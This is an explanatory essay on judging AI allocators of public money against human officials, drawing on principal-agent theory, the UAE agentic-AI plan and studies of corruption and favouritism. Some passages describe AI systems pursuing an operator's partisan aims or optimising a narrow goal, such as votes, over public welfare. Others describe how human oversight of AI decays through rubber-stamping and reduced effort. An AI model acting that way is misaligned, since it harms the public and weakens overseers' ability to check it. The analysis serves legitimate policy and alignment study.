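# Should AI systems that allocate public resources be judged against human officials?

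## What does it mean for an AI system to take over an official's allocation decisions?

Public resource allocation is the division of limited resources, such as money, housing, hospital places or government contracts, among people, places or programmes that could all use them. The allocator is whoever decides the division. In most countries politicians and civil servants do this work, but some governments have begun to hand parts of it to AI systems, and people disagree about what standard those systems should meet. Some want an absolute standard, such as requiring that the system's preferences match the public's or that its builders prove a limit on the harm it can do. Others answer that politicians and civil servants do not share the public's preferences exactly either, and that a system should be used if it does the job better than they do. Most of the ideas in this argument come from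 economics and political science and are older than AI, and one city's housing budget is enough to introduce them.

### Dividing a housing budget

In November 2023, Seattle voters approved the Housing Levy, a property tax that the Seattle Office of Housing expects to raise about $970 million between 2024 and 2030. Ballotpedia's *Seattle, Washington, Proposition 1, Housing Levy Property Tax Renewal Measure (November 2023)* lists about $707 million for producing and improving rental homes, $122 million for topping up rents for the poorest residents and stabilizing housing workers' wages, about $51 million for low-income homeowners, and $30 million for rent assistance and similar services for people at risk of eviction. The city also makes short-term loans for buying land and buildings.

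The city aims to create or preserve 3,516 homes with the rental money, well short of the need. Axios' *Seattle voters to decide on $970 million housing levy* (2023) cites a 2021 city-commissioned analysis that put the shortage at about 21,000 affordable homes.

Somebody has to choose, and the choice depends on both facts and values. The $30 million for preventing evictions is meant to stabilize 4,500 individuals and families (Housing Development Consortium, 2023), or about $6,700 each. The rental money comes to about $200,000 of levy funds per home, as much as it costs to help about 30 households through a crisis. But a new rental home stays affordable for 50 years or more, while rent help may only postpone an eviction. Better data would reduce the uncertainty about how long each kind of help lasts, but it can't settle how to weigh a secure home for a family in 2060 against keeping a family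 off the street this winter.

### Principals, agents and discretion

In economics, an agent is a party that makes decisions on behalf of another, called the principal. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, apply these terms to AI systems and give the usual reasons for delegating: the agent may have abilities or knowledge that the principal lacks, or may have more time. Seattle's voters, for example, don't have time to compare builders' bids.

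An agent is useful only if it has some discretion, meaning a range of choices it may make without asking. Korinek and Balwit point out that this discretion causes problems when the agent's aims differ from the principal's. Agency loss is whatever the principal loses because the agent's aims or effort are not what the principal wants. An official can cause it by skipping difficult files to get home early as well as by steering money to a friend.

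Principals can reduce the loss by limiting officials' discretion, but the limits can also rule out better decisions. In Seattle, at least 55 percent of the rental money has to support people earning no more than 30 percent of the area's median income. This rule protects the poorest tenants if the office would rather build for somebody else, but it also prevents the office from moving that money to a better use if it finds one.

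Korinek and Balwit call anything an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A goal in their sense is a summary of what the agent is attempting to achieve, and preferences are an ordering of outcomes. An AI system therefore has preferences about housing if its choices favour some outcomes over others in a way that people can describe and compare with what the public wants, even if it has no feelings about housing.

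### The chain from voter to caseworker

Voters do not delegate to a caseworker directly. Strøm, in the essay *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, treats parliamentary democracy as a set of delegation relationships, each with its own principal and agent. The book *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, which compares 17 West European countries from 1945 onwards, divides the process into four stages, from voters down to civil servants. Programmes that deal with people one at a time have a further link, between the managers of an agency and the officer who meets the applicant. Each link is a place where preferences can part, as in these invented examples:

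| Principal | Agent | How their preferences might differ over housing |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Members of parliament | Voters want the most homes for the money; a member wants homes that open before the next election |
| Parliament | Prime minister and cabinet | Parliament wants the full programme; the cabinet wants to save some of the money for a tax cut |
| Cabinet | The housing minister | The cabinet wants a balanced budget; the minister wants a bigger department |
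| The minister | Civil servants | The minister wants quick results; the civil servants want projects that no auditor will question |
| Agency managers | Front-line officer | Managers want the neediest served first; an officer with a long list takes the cases that close fastest |

Seattle follows a similar pattern, with a city council in place of the table's parliament and cabinet. The council put the levy on the ballot and directed the Office of Housing to write a spending plan every two years. The council adopts the plan and the funding policies that guide the office.

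 Somewhere below them a caseworker decides whether a particular family gets rent help this month.

Small differences can add up along such a chain. If each of five links lost 5 percent of what voters wanted, about 77 percent would remain at the end. Real losses need not multiply this way, and some cancel out, as when a cautious civil servant stalls a politician's vanity project.

An AI system could take over at any step in the chain of delegation from the public to officials, whether drafting the spending plan or picking the families who benefit. It would usually answer to the official one step up, and the public would remain several steps away. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if it pursues the goals of whoever operates it, and socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, counting everyone it affects. Suppose a minister wants housing money to go to marginal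 constituencies, and a system sends it there efficiently. The system is directly aligned but socially misaligned, because obeying the minister does not correct the minister's failure to serve the wider public.

"The public's preferences" is a simplification, since members of the public disagree. Korinek and Balwit regard full social alignment as unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ordering, in which society can rank some outcomes and has no settled view on others. For example, nearly everyone in Seattle would agree that a repaired home is better than an empty one, but they would not all agree on how many prevented evictions are worth as much as one new home.

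### Different aims, poor information and inconsistency

An allocation can go wrong even when everyone has the right aims. Suppose an officer has $1 million to fund one of two services that prevent evictions. The northern service would prevent 150 evictions and the southern one 120, and the public's only aim is to prevent as many as possible.

Anna lives in the south and wants the money spent near home, so she funds the southern service. Ben wants to prevent as many evictions as he can, but he also funds the southern service because his three-year-old figures show that it prevents more. Carla has the right aims and the right figures, but she decides such cases differently from week to week and funds the southern service half the time. Anna's choice and Ben's each lead to 30 avoidable evictions, and Carla's inconsistency leads to 15 on average. Only Anna's 30 count as agency loss, because she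 is the only one who is misaligned.

The three officials also need different remedies. New figures would correct Ben's decisions but not Anna's, and a fixed scoring rule would make Carla's more consistent. To correct Anna's, the principal has to change her incentives, reduce her discretion or replace her. A single decision is not enough to tell the three apart, because they may all send the same cheque to the same service. Over many decisions, Carla's choices scatter, while Anna's and Ben's lean the same way. The simplest way to tell Anna and Ben apart is to give both of them the new figures and see whose decisions change. An AI system can have any of these faults too, so a bad allocation is not enough to prove that the system is misaligned.

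In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish an agent's values from the accuracy of its beliefs. They also consider its reach, the set of actions and decision problems open to it. In their view, a rational principal weighs all three against one another, so better accuracy can make up for somewhat worse values.

A fourth officer, David, has current figures but slightly favours the south, counting one southern eviction as worth 1.1 northern ones. He scores the southern service at 132 and the northern one at 150, so he funds the northern one, as the public would wish. He does better than Ben, whose aims are perfect. David would choose wrongly only if the southern service could prevent between 137 and 149 evictions, and then his choice would prevent at most 13 fewer evictions than funding the northern service.

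David is approximately aligned, meaning that his preferences are close but not identical to his principal's. His misalignment is mild because he cares about the same thing as the public and only weighs it differently. An agent may also ignore something the public cares about, such as whether the families it helps are homeless again a month later. Korinek and Balwit warn of systems that optimise one subgoal at the expense of others, and they expect the problem to matter more as systems grow more powerful.

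### Advising, deciding with sign-off and deciding alone

How much harm an imperfect AI system can do depends on how much of the decision it controls. At the lowest level, the system only advises. It ranks the applications for rent help, and an officer reads them and chooses. With human sign-off, the system chooses, but an officer must approve the choice before any money is paid. When the system decides alone, it approves or refuses each application, and an official reviews a case only if somebody complains. An agency can combine these arrangements, for instance by letting the system decide small grants alone and requiring an officer's approval for large ones.

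The line between advising an official and deciding for them is not always clear. An officer with 200 recommendations to approve before lunch is signing off mostly in name. Advice also carries risks. *Friend or Foe* (2025) examines a designer who takes recommendations from an AI system without knowing whether it is aligned. A misaligned system can make predictions that match established data and still give harmful recommendations, so checking its predictions is not enough. The designer must also decide how much discretion to give the system and what information to reveal to it. Limiting either makes the system less useful if it turns out to be aligned.

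### The United Arab Emirates plan

Governments are already making these choices. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. On 23 April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that within two years it would move half of its government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions without human intervention. In the Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government plans to introduce the systems in phases and continuously assess their effects. It will also assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the new standards, which gives them a reason to limit human checks.

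Most of the work since then has been preparation. In May the government launched four AI agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* says the procurement agent "supports procurement teams", so it is an adviser. According to *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM, the project's first phase consisted of building staff skills, surveying government services and setting priorities, and the projects that ministries had submitted were still waiting for launch in September.

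The UAE finance ministry has come closest to using AI for allocation itself. Khaleej Times' *UAE ministry explores Agentic AI to streamline financial services* (2026) describes a September consultation on using AI agents in budget preparation, transfers between programmes and procurement. The ministry was still working out what reviews and safeguards it would need before moving from testing to use. Ministers still set the budget themselves. Arab News' *UAE approves $80bn federal budget plan for 2027–2029* reports that the Cabinet approved 90.1 billion dirhams for 2027, with 38.4 percent for social development and pensions.

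Some systems in individual emirates do complete transactions. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences automatically, and Ajman announced its first trade licence renewal by agentic AI in July, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). Officials have handed over work in both cases, but licence renewal is a poor guide to allocation because renewing one trader's licence takes nothing from the next trader.

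On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. The target in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) is now a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, services and procedures. A procurement agent that only advises would meet that description but would hardly meet the one from April. The Cabinet may have lowered its aim or only changed its phrasing. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026) reported that two days later the crown prince of Dubai again spoke of transforming half of the government "through Agentic AI".

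At the same November meeting, the Cabinet reviewed a housing programme that has issued more than 75,000 support decisions since 1999. These were worth over 54 billion dirhams in total, or roughly 720,000 dirhams each. Neither version of the target specifies whether an AI agent would advise on such decisions, propose them for an official to sign, or make them alone.

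## Why compare AI allocators with officials and not with an ideal?

Whatever role the Emirates gives its AI agents, someone will still have to decide which families get housing support. The case for letting an AI system do it starts from that fact and has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone has to divide limited public resources.
2. Every available allocator, human or machine, is imperfectly aligned with the public.
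3. The right way to judge an option is to compare it with the best alternative available.
4. So governments should prefer an AI system to officials if it allocates better than they do.

The conclusion is conditional. A person can accept it and still think that no present system divides money better than a competent housing office.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. If a city can't agree on how to spend its housing money, nobody gets any, which is also a way of dividing it. Even a lottery needs someone to decide who may enter.

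The other steps are more open to attack. People who expect AI systems to become far more capable than any official object that premise 2 treats all imperfections alike. They think a difference in preferences that does little harm in a caseworker could do a lot in a system with much greater reach. Others reject premise 3 because they believe citizens are owed a decision by someone who must answer for it, or a proven limit on harm, however badly the alternatives perform. The last step is open to worries about correlated error and revocability. A system might do better than officials on each application and still be worse to have in charge if its mistakes all come at once or if the government can't take its authority back.

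### From Hume to "human algorithms"

The idea that governments must make do with flawed agents is much older than AI. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, discusses the maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave. Hume thought people were mostly more honest than that in private life, but he accepted the maxim for politics because people will do things for their party that they would be ashamed to do for themselves. An assembly also decides by majority, so it acts selfishly whenever self-interest sways most of its members. Hume's remedy was to divide power so that each group serves the public by pursuing its own interest.

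In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison made a similar case for the proposed US constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Madison regarded dependence on the people as the main control on a government, but he also wanted "auxiliary precautions" that would give each department the means and motive to resist the others.

Both writers were willing to use imperfect agents, but neither would have trusted an official merely for being less of a knave than the last one. They relied on checks, which work on officials because they want to keep their posts and reputations. Anyone who wants to replace an official with an AI system has to explain which checks would work on the system.

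The best-known statement of premise 3 comes from economics. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that private firms would invest too little in invention, and concluded that government or another nonprofit body should finance it. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, replied that Arrow could not know this from examining private firms alone. Demsetz called the mistake the "nirvana approach", which means judging a real institution inefficient because it falls short of an ideal one. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches only the first contestant and then gives the prize to the second.

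Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies, and all of them turn up in arguments about AI. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to assume that the alternative is better without examining it. Opponents of AI commit it if they reject a system for its errors without asking how many errors officials in the housing office make. Supporters commit it if they treat a list of officials' failings as proof that a machine would do better.

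The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore what must be given up to get an improvement. Suppose an agency demands proof of perfect alignment before it lets an AI system handle any rent help. If the system would have prevented more evictions than officials do, some families lose their homes during the wait. The "people could be different" fallacy is to count on people behaving in ways they don't. A plan that relies on an officer carefully studying 200 recommendations in one morning is an example.

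Ideals are still useful. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes a passage in which Demsetz allows economists to measure every practical option against an ideal and choose the one that comes closest. Seattle, for instance, would need some idea of a good division to tell whether an AI system divides the levy better than its housing office does.

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, applied this kind of comparison to AI in government. They argue that governments already run on algorithms, because brains work algorithmically and legislatures, courts and agencies decide by following procedures. These "human algorithms" suffer from fatigue, prejudice and groupthink, and outsiders often can't see how they reach their results. Coglianese and Lai therefore ask whether digital algorithms work better than human ones, without requiring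 them to be perfect. Their companion chapter, *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), offers administrators a practical version of the test, which a system passes if it is "just better than the status quo". A mediocre chatbot may pass if people now wait hours on the telephone for help.

Coglianese (2021) had already made a bolder argument about agency loss in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*. A national programme depends on thousands of officials, any of whom may shirk or drift from the purpose of the law. Coglianese argues that an automated system can prevent this if the people who design and oversee it follow the law. A machine learning system also needs a mathematically exact goal, which could push legislators to state their aims more clearly. His main worry was that an automated state might lack empathy, so he wanted people to keep the chance to be heard by a human.

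The point about exact goals is less convincing for AI agents that work from written instructions. An agent told to "spend the levy fairly" can begin before anyone has decided how many prevented evictions are worth one new home. It then has to weigh them itself, so the legislature is again relying on an agent's discretion.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The premises support the weak conclusion that imperfect alignment alone is no reason to refuse an AI system. If it were, it would also rule out every official, leaving nobody to allocate resources. Someone can accept this and still reject the stronger conclusion that a system deserves authority as soon as it does better than officials, because there may be other reasons to refuse it.

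The strong conclusion doesn't follow from premise 3 either, because officials as they now work may not be the best available alternative. Carla, the inconsistent officer, caused 15 avoidable evictions on average when she chose between two services. An AI system that caused 10 would do better than Carla, but a one-line rule to fund whichever service prevents more evictions would cause none, because Carla has accurate figures. A city that compared the system only with Carla would give the system authority and overlook the rule, which is cheaper and works better.

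Also, a system that makes better choices than an officer does not necessarily deserve the authority to decide. Its recommendations are probably worth reading, but the city could get some or all of the benefit of its better choices by keeping it as an adviser. The city would then have to ask what it gains by letting the system decide alone.

Coglianese and Lai think an agency should automate a task only if it has enough money and expertise, a precise goal, and plenty of data that fit the people the system will evaluate. Even then, they say, the agency must examine how well the system does the task, how it treats the people who use it, and how it affects everyone else. They would accept a few more mis-sorted letters in return for much cheaper post, but they would be far more reluctant to accept missed safety risks on oil rigs.

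Demsetz would have questioned their claim that the limits of human decision-making "almost singlehandedly make the case" for government use of AI. Taken literally, this repeats the skating judge's mistake, though their own test would correct it by also requiring evidence about the machine.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this reasoning the "Awful Human Argument". They agree that people often decide badly, but deny that this makes algorithms better. They also doubt that human and machine decisions are comparable, since machines give more weight to what can be counted. This changes the nature of the decision and may leave out the rest of a person's life.

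If human and machine decisions could not be compared, a city would have no grounds for preferring its officers either. The objection that they can't be compared is more persuasive as a warning about measurement. Suppose a city scores its officers and an AI system by evictions prevented per dollar. An officer who spends an hour helping a frightened tenant understand a court letter gets a lower score, even if the public would want that hour spent. The AI system might score higher only because the measure leaves out part of the officer's job.

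### Which officials?

"Better than officials" could mean better than the average official, the best one, an official who uses AI, or a whole agency with its appeals and audits. Suppose a city receives 1,000 applications for rent help, and an AI system deciding alone would get 150 of them wrong. Whether the system is better than officials depends on which of these comparisons is used.

| Human baseline | Wrong decisions | The AI system alone, with 150 wrong |
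|---|---|---|
| Average officer | 200 | Does better |
| Best officer | 110 | Does worse |
| Average officer advised by the AI system | 140 | Does slightly worse |
| Average officer, after appeals and audits | 120 | Does worse |

The best officer is a demanding baseline but perhaps not a real alternative, because one person can't read every application. She becomes a real alternative if the city can teach her methods to her colleagues or send her the hardest cases. An officer with AI advice is already a real alternative, but the city would be paying a whole staff to avoid 10 mistakes, and might prefer to spend that money on rent.

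The last row is unfair to the AI system because it includes appeals and audits for the officers but not for the system. Applicants could appeal against the system's decisions too. Appeals and audits correct 80 of the officers' 200 mistakes, or 40 percent, leaving 120. If they corrected the same share of the system's mistakes, 90 would remain. If they corrected less than 20 percent, more mistakes would remain than with the officers. The result therefore depends on how well people can spot and challenge the system's mistakes, which testing the system alone can't measure.

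Premise 3 supports comparing whole arrangements that the city could set up, including the checks and costs of each. Madison's reasoning supports the same comparison, since he never proposed relying on officials without checks on them. The average officer still matters to an applicant, who will probably deal with one if the city changes nothing.

Bail hearings allocate freedom and jail places rather than money, but they are real cases where the baseline matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) studied judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's advice on whom to release before trial. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, compared with letting the algorithm release the same share of defendants. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the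 algorithm, but the other 10 percent did better.

Automation would be the better choice on these figures if the city had to set one policy for every judge, but if it could identify the best tenth of judges, it would do better to let them keep their discretion. They are hard to pick out by background because they resemble their colleagues in age, politics and experience. The one notable difference is that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

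*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomised trial, judges saw an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. The advice did not make their decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges did, whether or not they saw its advice. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well if released without bail.

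The two studies looked at different courts and algorithms and measured success differently. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so an algorithm could not score worse for being too strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted each needless demand for cash as an error. A city comparing an AI system with its housing officers would face the same choice. It could give both the same budget and compare how well each spends it, or let each decide how many families to help and count wrongful refusals as well.

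### Why the baseline moves

All these comparisons assume that officials work as hard after an AI system arrives as they did before. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, showed why they may not. In their model, an official and an AI system both try to find out which project is worth funding. The system succeeds with probability E, without effort. The official succeeds with probability e, which is also her level of effort, and she dislikes effort. Whichever of them has authority follows its own findings, or the other's if it has none.

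The system always picks the public's favourite project when it succeeds. The official prefers a different project, which gives the public only a share α of what its favourite would. The public's favourite in turn gives the official only a share β of what she would get from her own. If the public's favourite is worth 1 to the public, the average results are:

- αe + (1 − e)E if the official has authority;
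- E + (1 − E)αe if the AI system has authority.

In this model, giving the system authority can be worse only because it reduces the official's effort. When the system has authority, her work matters only if the system finds nothing, so she has less reason to do it. In one simple version, her effort is 1 − βE if she has authority and 1 − E if the system has it.

Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and the system succeeds half the time. If the official has authority, her effort is 0.9 and the public gets 0.86. If the system has authority, her effort falls to 0.5 and the public gets 0.725. An analyst who assumed her effort would stay at 0.9 would predict 0.905 and wrongly recommend giving the system authority.

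In the same version of the model, an official with no AI system to fall back on always finds the answer, and the public gets 0.9, which is more than it gets under either arrangement with the system. The system would have to succeed about 89 percent of the time before giving it authority made the public better off. These numbers depend on an assumption about how burdensome effort is, and that assumption favors an official working alone, since no real official always finds the answer. Still, the public does worse with the system even though it is perfectly aligned, so the loss comes entirely from the change in the official's effort.

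Athey and colleagues find that a principal might choose a less reliable AI system, or a biased one, to keep the official working. The case for giving the system authority is stronger when the official's preferences are far from the public's. In the paper's model, the system should always have authority if its probability of success is at least a threshold, α.

Advice alone can also change how much people find out for themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives AI advice, decides how much more to investigate, and then acts. They prove that advice can lower the average quality of the final decision when there are three or more possible states of the world, but never when there are only two, such as a family that will or won't be evicted without help. The advice may make an officer confident enough to stop asking questions whose answers would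 have changed her mind. This can happen even when she wants exactly the same result as the public, because she has to do the work of investigating.

Checking becomes harder to sustain as AI systems improve. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person may rationally accept an AI system's answer even when her own would be more accurate, if the gain is too small to justify the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose checking a file takes $5 worth of an officer's effort and she earns a bonus only for catching a mistake. To cover her effort, the bonus must be $50 if the system errs in one file out of 10, and $500 if it errs in one out of 100.

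People may also respond to AI advice for reasons other than effort. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear from a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it. If that is right, a system can change what officials do without giving them any new information about the defendant.

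An agency therefore can't assume that this year's officials would perform alongside an AI system as last year's did without one. But it can influence their performance. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) looks for payment rules that keep people checking while keeping the cost under control. To compare such arrangements fairly, an agency would have to run each one long enough for its officers to settle into new habits. A trial like Dane County's, which varies the advice from case to case, measures the effect of a single recommendation well. It can easily miss a gradual loss of diligence, because an officer who has grown careless may also be careless in the cases without advice.

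## How well do human officials allocate on the public's behalf?

Economists and political scientists have long used old accounts, maps and election returns to measure how well officials allocate public resources. They usually compare two records of the same money or track how spending changes when a new official takes charge. They have found officials favouring their own people, stealing, spending on whatever wins votes, and treating similar claims differently. How serious each failure becomes depends heavily on who is monitoring the officials.

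### Favouring one's own

Between 1963 and 2011, Kenya spent more of its development budget on roads than on anything else, and the president's office closely controlled where they went. *The Value of Democracy* (Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues, 2015) uses road spending to measure how much presidents favour their own ethnic group. Kenya suits this purpose because a single group is the majority in 38 of its 41 districts. For each year, the paper divides each district's share of road spending by its share of the population. A score of 1 means the district got the national average per person, and 2 means twice that.

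Over the whole period, districts that shared the president's ethnicity got about twice as much money as their population implied. Under autocracy, from the end of 1969 to the end of 1992, they got nearly three times as much as their population implied. When Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, died in 1978 and Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, took over, the money going to Kalenjin districts rose from about half to nearly three times what their population implied.

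Need is a poor explanation for the extra roads in the president's districts. Burgess and colleagues tested it by drawing up an imaginary network. They ranked pairs of towns by their combined population divided by the distance between them, then worked down the list, laying the same length of paved road that Kenya built in each period. The imaginary network showed no sign of favouring the president's districts.

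Kenya became a one-party state during Kenyatta's presidency and stopped being one during Moi's, so a change of leader can't explain why favouritism rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1990s. Burgess and colleagues credit the fall to a freer press, a more active parliament and courts, and louder civil society groups.

They also say that favouritism disappears under democracy, which slightly overstates their findings. They have much better evidence that democracy reduced favouritism than that it ended it. In their preferred estimate for the democratic years, the president's districts still received extra spending per person equal to about 40 percent of the national average. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero or well above 40 percent.

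A president can favor his own group purely out of self-interest. In the paper's model, he cares only about how much he can take for himself. He needs his own group's support to stay in office, and the group will support him as long as it expects a president from the other group to treat it worse. So he taxes everybody heavily and gives his own group just enough roads to keep it loyal. His group does better than the other, but both do worse than they would under an honest government. On this account, replacing him with a similar president from another group only changes which group gets the roads, as happened in 1978, and the remedy is to limit what any president can do.

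In *Regional Favoritism*, Hodler and Raschky (2014) looked for the same pattern as in Kenya across 126 countries. They used satellite images of lights at night, which track economic activity fairly well, because few governments publish comparable spending figures for each region. Their data cover 38,427 regions from 1992 to 2009. They asked whether a region grew brighter relative to the rest of its country while somebody born there was in power.

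Hodler and Raschky found that a leader's birth region gave off about 4 percent more light at night, on average, while the leader was in office, which they estimate corresponds to about 1 percent more GDP. In countries with weak political institutions, the gains were about 30 percent in light and 9 percent in GDP. Leaders took a few years to start helping their birthplaces and got better at it with practice, especially after about 12 years in office. Most democracies would have made them leave by then, and Hodler and Raschky consider enforcing term limits crucial. The extra light faded after the leader left, so the favours rarely brought the region lasting growth.

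*Regional Favoritism* (Düben, Hodler and Raschky, 2026) repeated the exercise with new data and many more countries and found the same pattern. *Ethnic Favoritism* (De Luca, Hodler and colleagues, 2018) studied around 140 multiethnic countries and found that leaders' ethnic homelands grew 7 to 10 percent brighter. The effect also appeared in democracies, in richer countries and outside Africa.

Night lights reflect the combined effect of many policies and of private businesses moving closer to political power, so they are good for detecting favouritism but poor for establishing which official is responsible. For example, a president's home town could grow brighter because a bank opened there, even if the budget office divided its money fairly that year.

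### Money that never arrives

In the early 1990s Uganda's government paid a grant for every primary school pupil, to cover books, chalk and other supplies. The treasury sent the money to district offices, which were supposed to pass it on to schools. *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) compares what the government released between 1991 and 1995 with what 250 schools recorded receiving. On average, schools received only 13 percent of the grant money they were due, and most received nothing.

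The schools had little reason to understate their income, because they kept the records for their own use and parents, who paid most of the costs, wanted to see them. Cheque records show that the central government released nearly all the money, and the districts confirmed receiving it. Almost all of the loss therefore happened between the districts and the schools.

Reinikka and Svensson considered whether district officials had moved the money to something they thought more urgent, such as a clinic, which could be a defensible use of discretion. They found no increase in spending on other services, and most parents and teachers did not know the grant existed. Local accounts suggested that much of the money went on politics, including higher allowances for councillors and local officers.

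Schools in richer areas lost less of the grant, probably because parents there were better able to find out what the school was owed and complain. A grant that looked neutral on paper therefore favoured the better off. Teachers' pay was harder to withhold because teachers knew their own salaries. Even so, about 20 percent of salaries in 1993 went to teachers who did not exist.

Reinikka and Svensson also collected results from similar surveys elsewhere. In Tanzania, 57 percent of the money for school supplies and other non-wage costs never reached the schools. In Ghana the loss was 49 percent, though the schools there were answering from memory. Zambia is the most useful case because it had two grants at once. Most of the money from the grant that gave every school a fixed sum arrived, but only about a quarter of the money that district offices handed out at their own discretion reached schools.

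A fixed rule doesn't always stop officials from stealing. Uganda's grant was set at a fixed amount per pupil, and the money still went missing. Staff at most Ugandan schools had never heard of the grant, while Zambian school staff understood their fixed grant well. A rule seems to help mainly when the people it protects know what it entitles them to.

The Ugandan case also shows a limit on what an AI allocator could fix. A flawless system at the treasury would have calculated the same grants and sent them to the same district offices. It would have helped only if it had also taken over delivery, which ordinary bank transfers to each school might have done without AI.

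### What audits and newspapers changed

The best evidence on catching officials who steal public money comes from an experiment in Indonesia. In 2003, 608 villages in East and Central Java were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A village typically had about $8,800 of public money for the work, more than its usual budget for a year. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, randomly chose some of the villages and told them before construction began that government auditors would check the project. The other villages faced the normal 4 percent chance of an audit.

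When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate how much material they contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost and compared that with what the village had reported spending. He also had test roads built to measure how much material is lost when nobody steals any. After adjusting for those losses, he found that an average of 24 percent of the spending was missing.

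Announcing that road projects were certain to be audited cut the share of money that went missing from roughly 28 percent to just under 20. That is a large improvement for one announcement, but nearly a fifth of the money still went missing. Auditors mostly found faulty procedures and seldom found proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly had to fear hearing the results read out at a village meeting. More of the jobs on audited roads also went to relatives of the people running the project, which suggests that some officials replaced theft with favouritism.

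Olken also tried to enlist villagers by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but the share of spending that went missing barely changed on average. The invitations did reduce missing wages, because underpaid workers have good reason to complain. Materials made up about three-quarters of the spending, though, and each villager loses very little when the gravel is laid too thin. Anonymous comment forms helped only where schools distributed them, which kept village leaders from steering the forms to their friends.

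In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed Olken's data and reached a more favorable conclusion about monitoring by villagers. The invitations and forms substantially reduced missing money in villages that were not certain to be audited, but the effect disappeared where an audit was certain. They argue that people stop monitoring when they believe somebody more powerful is doing it for them. Similarly, the official in Athey and colleagues' model makes less effort when an AI system has authority. An agency that estimates the benefit of each check separately and adds up the results will therefore overestimate their combined benefit.

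Uganda tried publicity on a larger scale. After the school survey, the government began publishing each month's grants in newspapers so that schools could see what they were owed. Reinikka and Svensson, in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, judged the campaign highly successful, and by 2001 about 80 percent of the grant was reaching schools. Schools with access to newspapers improved more than those without, which strongly suggests that the information helped.

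How much it mattered is less certain. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, points out that Uganda made many other changes in the same years, including abolishing school fees, putting each grant in a separate bank account, and accepting aid from donors who insisted on monitoring. The grant programme also grew enormously, so although officials were taking a much smaller share of the money, Hubbard calculates that the sum going astray fell by only 12 percent after inflation.

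The same figures imply that the money reaching schools rose from under 2 billion shillings to about 32 billion, before adjusting for inflation, even though that calculation makes the reform sound like a near failure. A school head would care far more about that increase than about the 12 percent. Anyone setting a human baseline has to decide whether to count what officials lose or what they deliver, because the two measures can make the same office look very different.

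### When voters reward the wrong thing

Disaster spending in the United States is a harder case than theft, because officials may be doing exactly what voters reward. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with county results in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, tracking each county over time and adjusting for national swings. The president's party won more votes where the government had paid for disaster relief, but it gained nothing measurable from spending on preparation, such as flood control.

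Preparation was nevertheless the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an average dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage, roughly half of that within one election cycle. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent about 16 times as much on relief ($3.05 billion a year) as on preparation ($195 million a year).

The $15 figure may be too high, because governments tend to spend on preparation where a disaster has just struck, and such places would often suffer less damage in the next few years anyway. When Healy and Malhotra adjusted for earlier damage, the estimated benefit shrank somewhat but did not disappear. Even if the true return were a third as large, preparation would still have saved far more than it cost.

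New officials would face the same incentives, and an AI system told to spend money wherever it wins votes would follow them too. A more capable system might neglect flood defences even more, because it could estimate more accurately how few votes they win. Voters would be worse off even though the system was funding what they reward at the polls.

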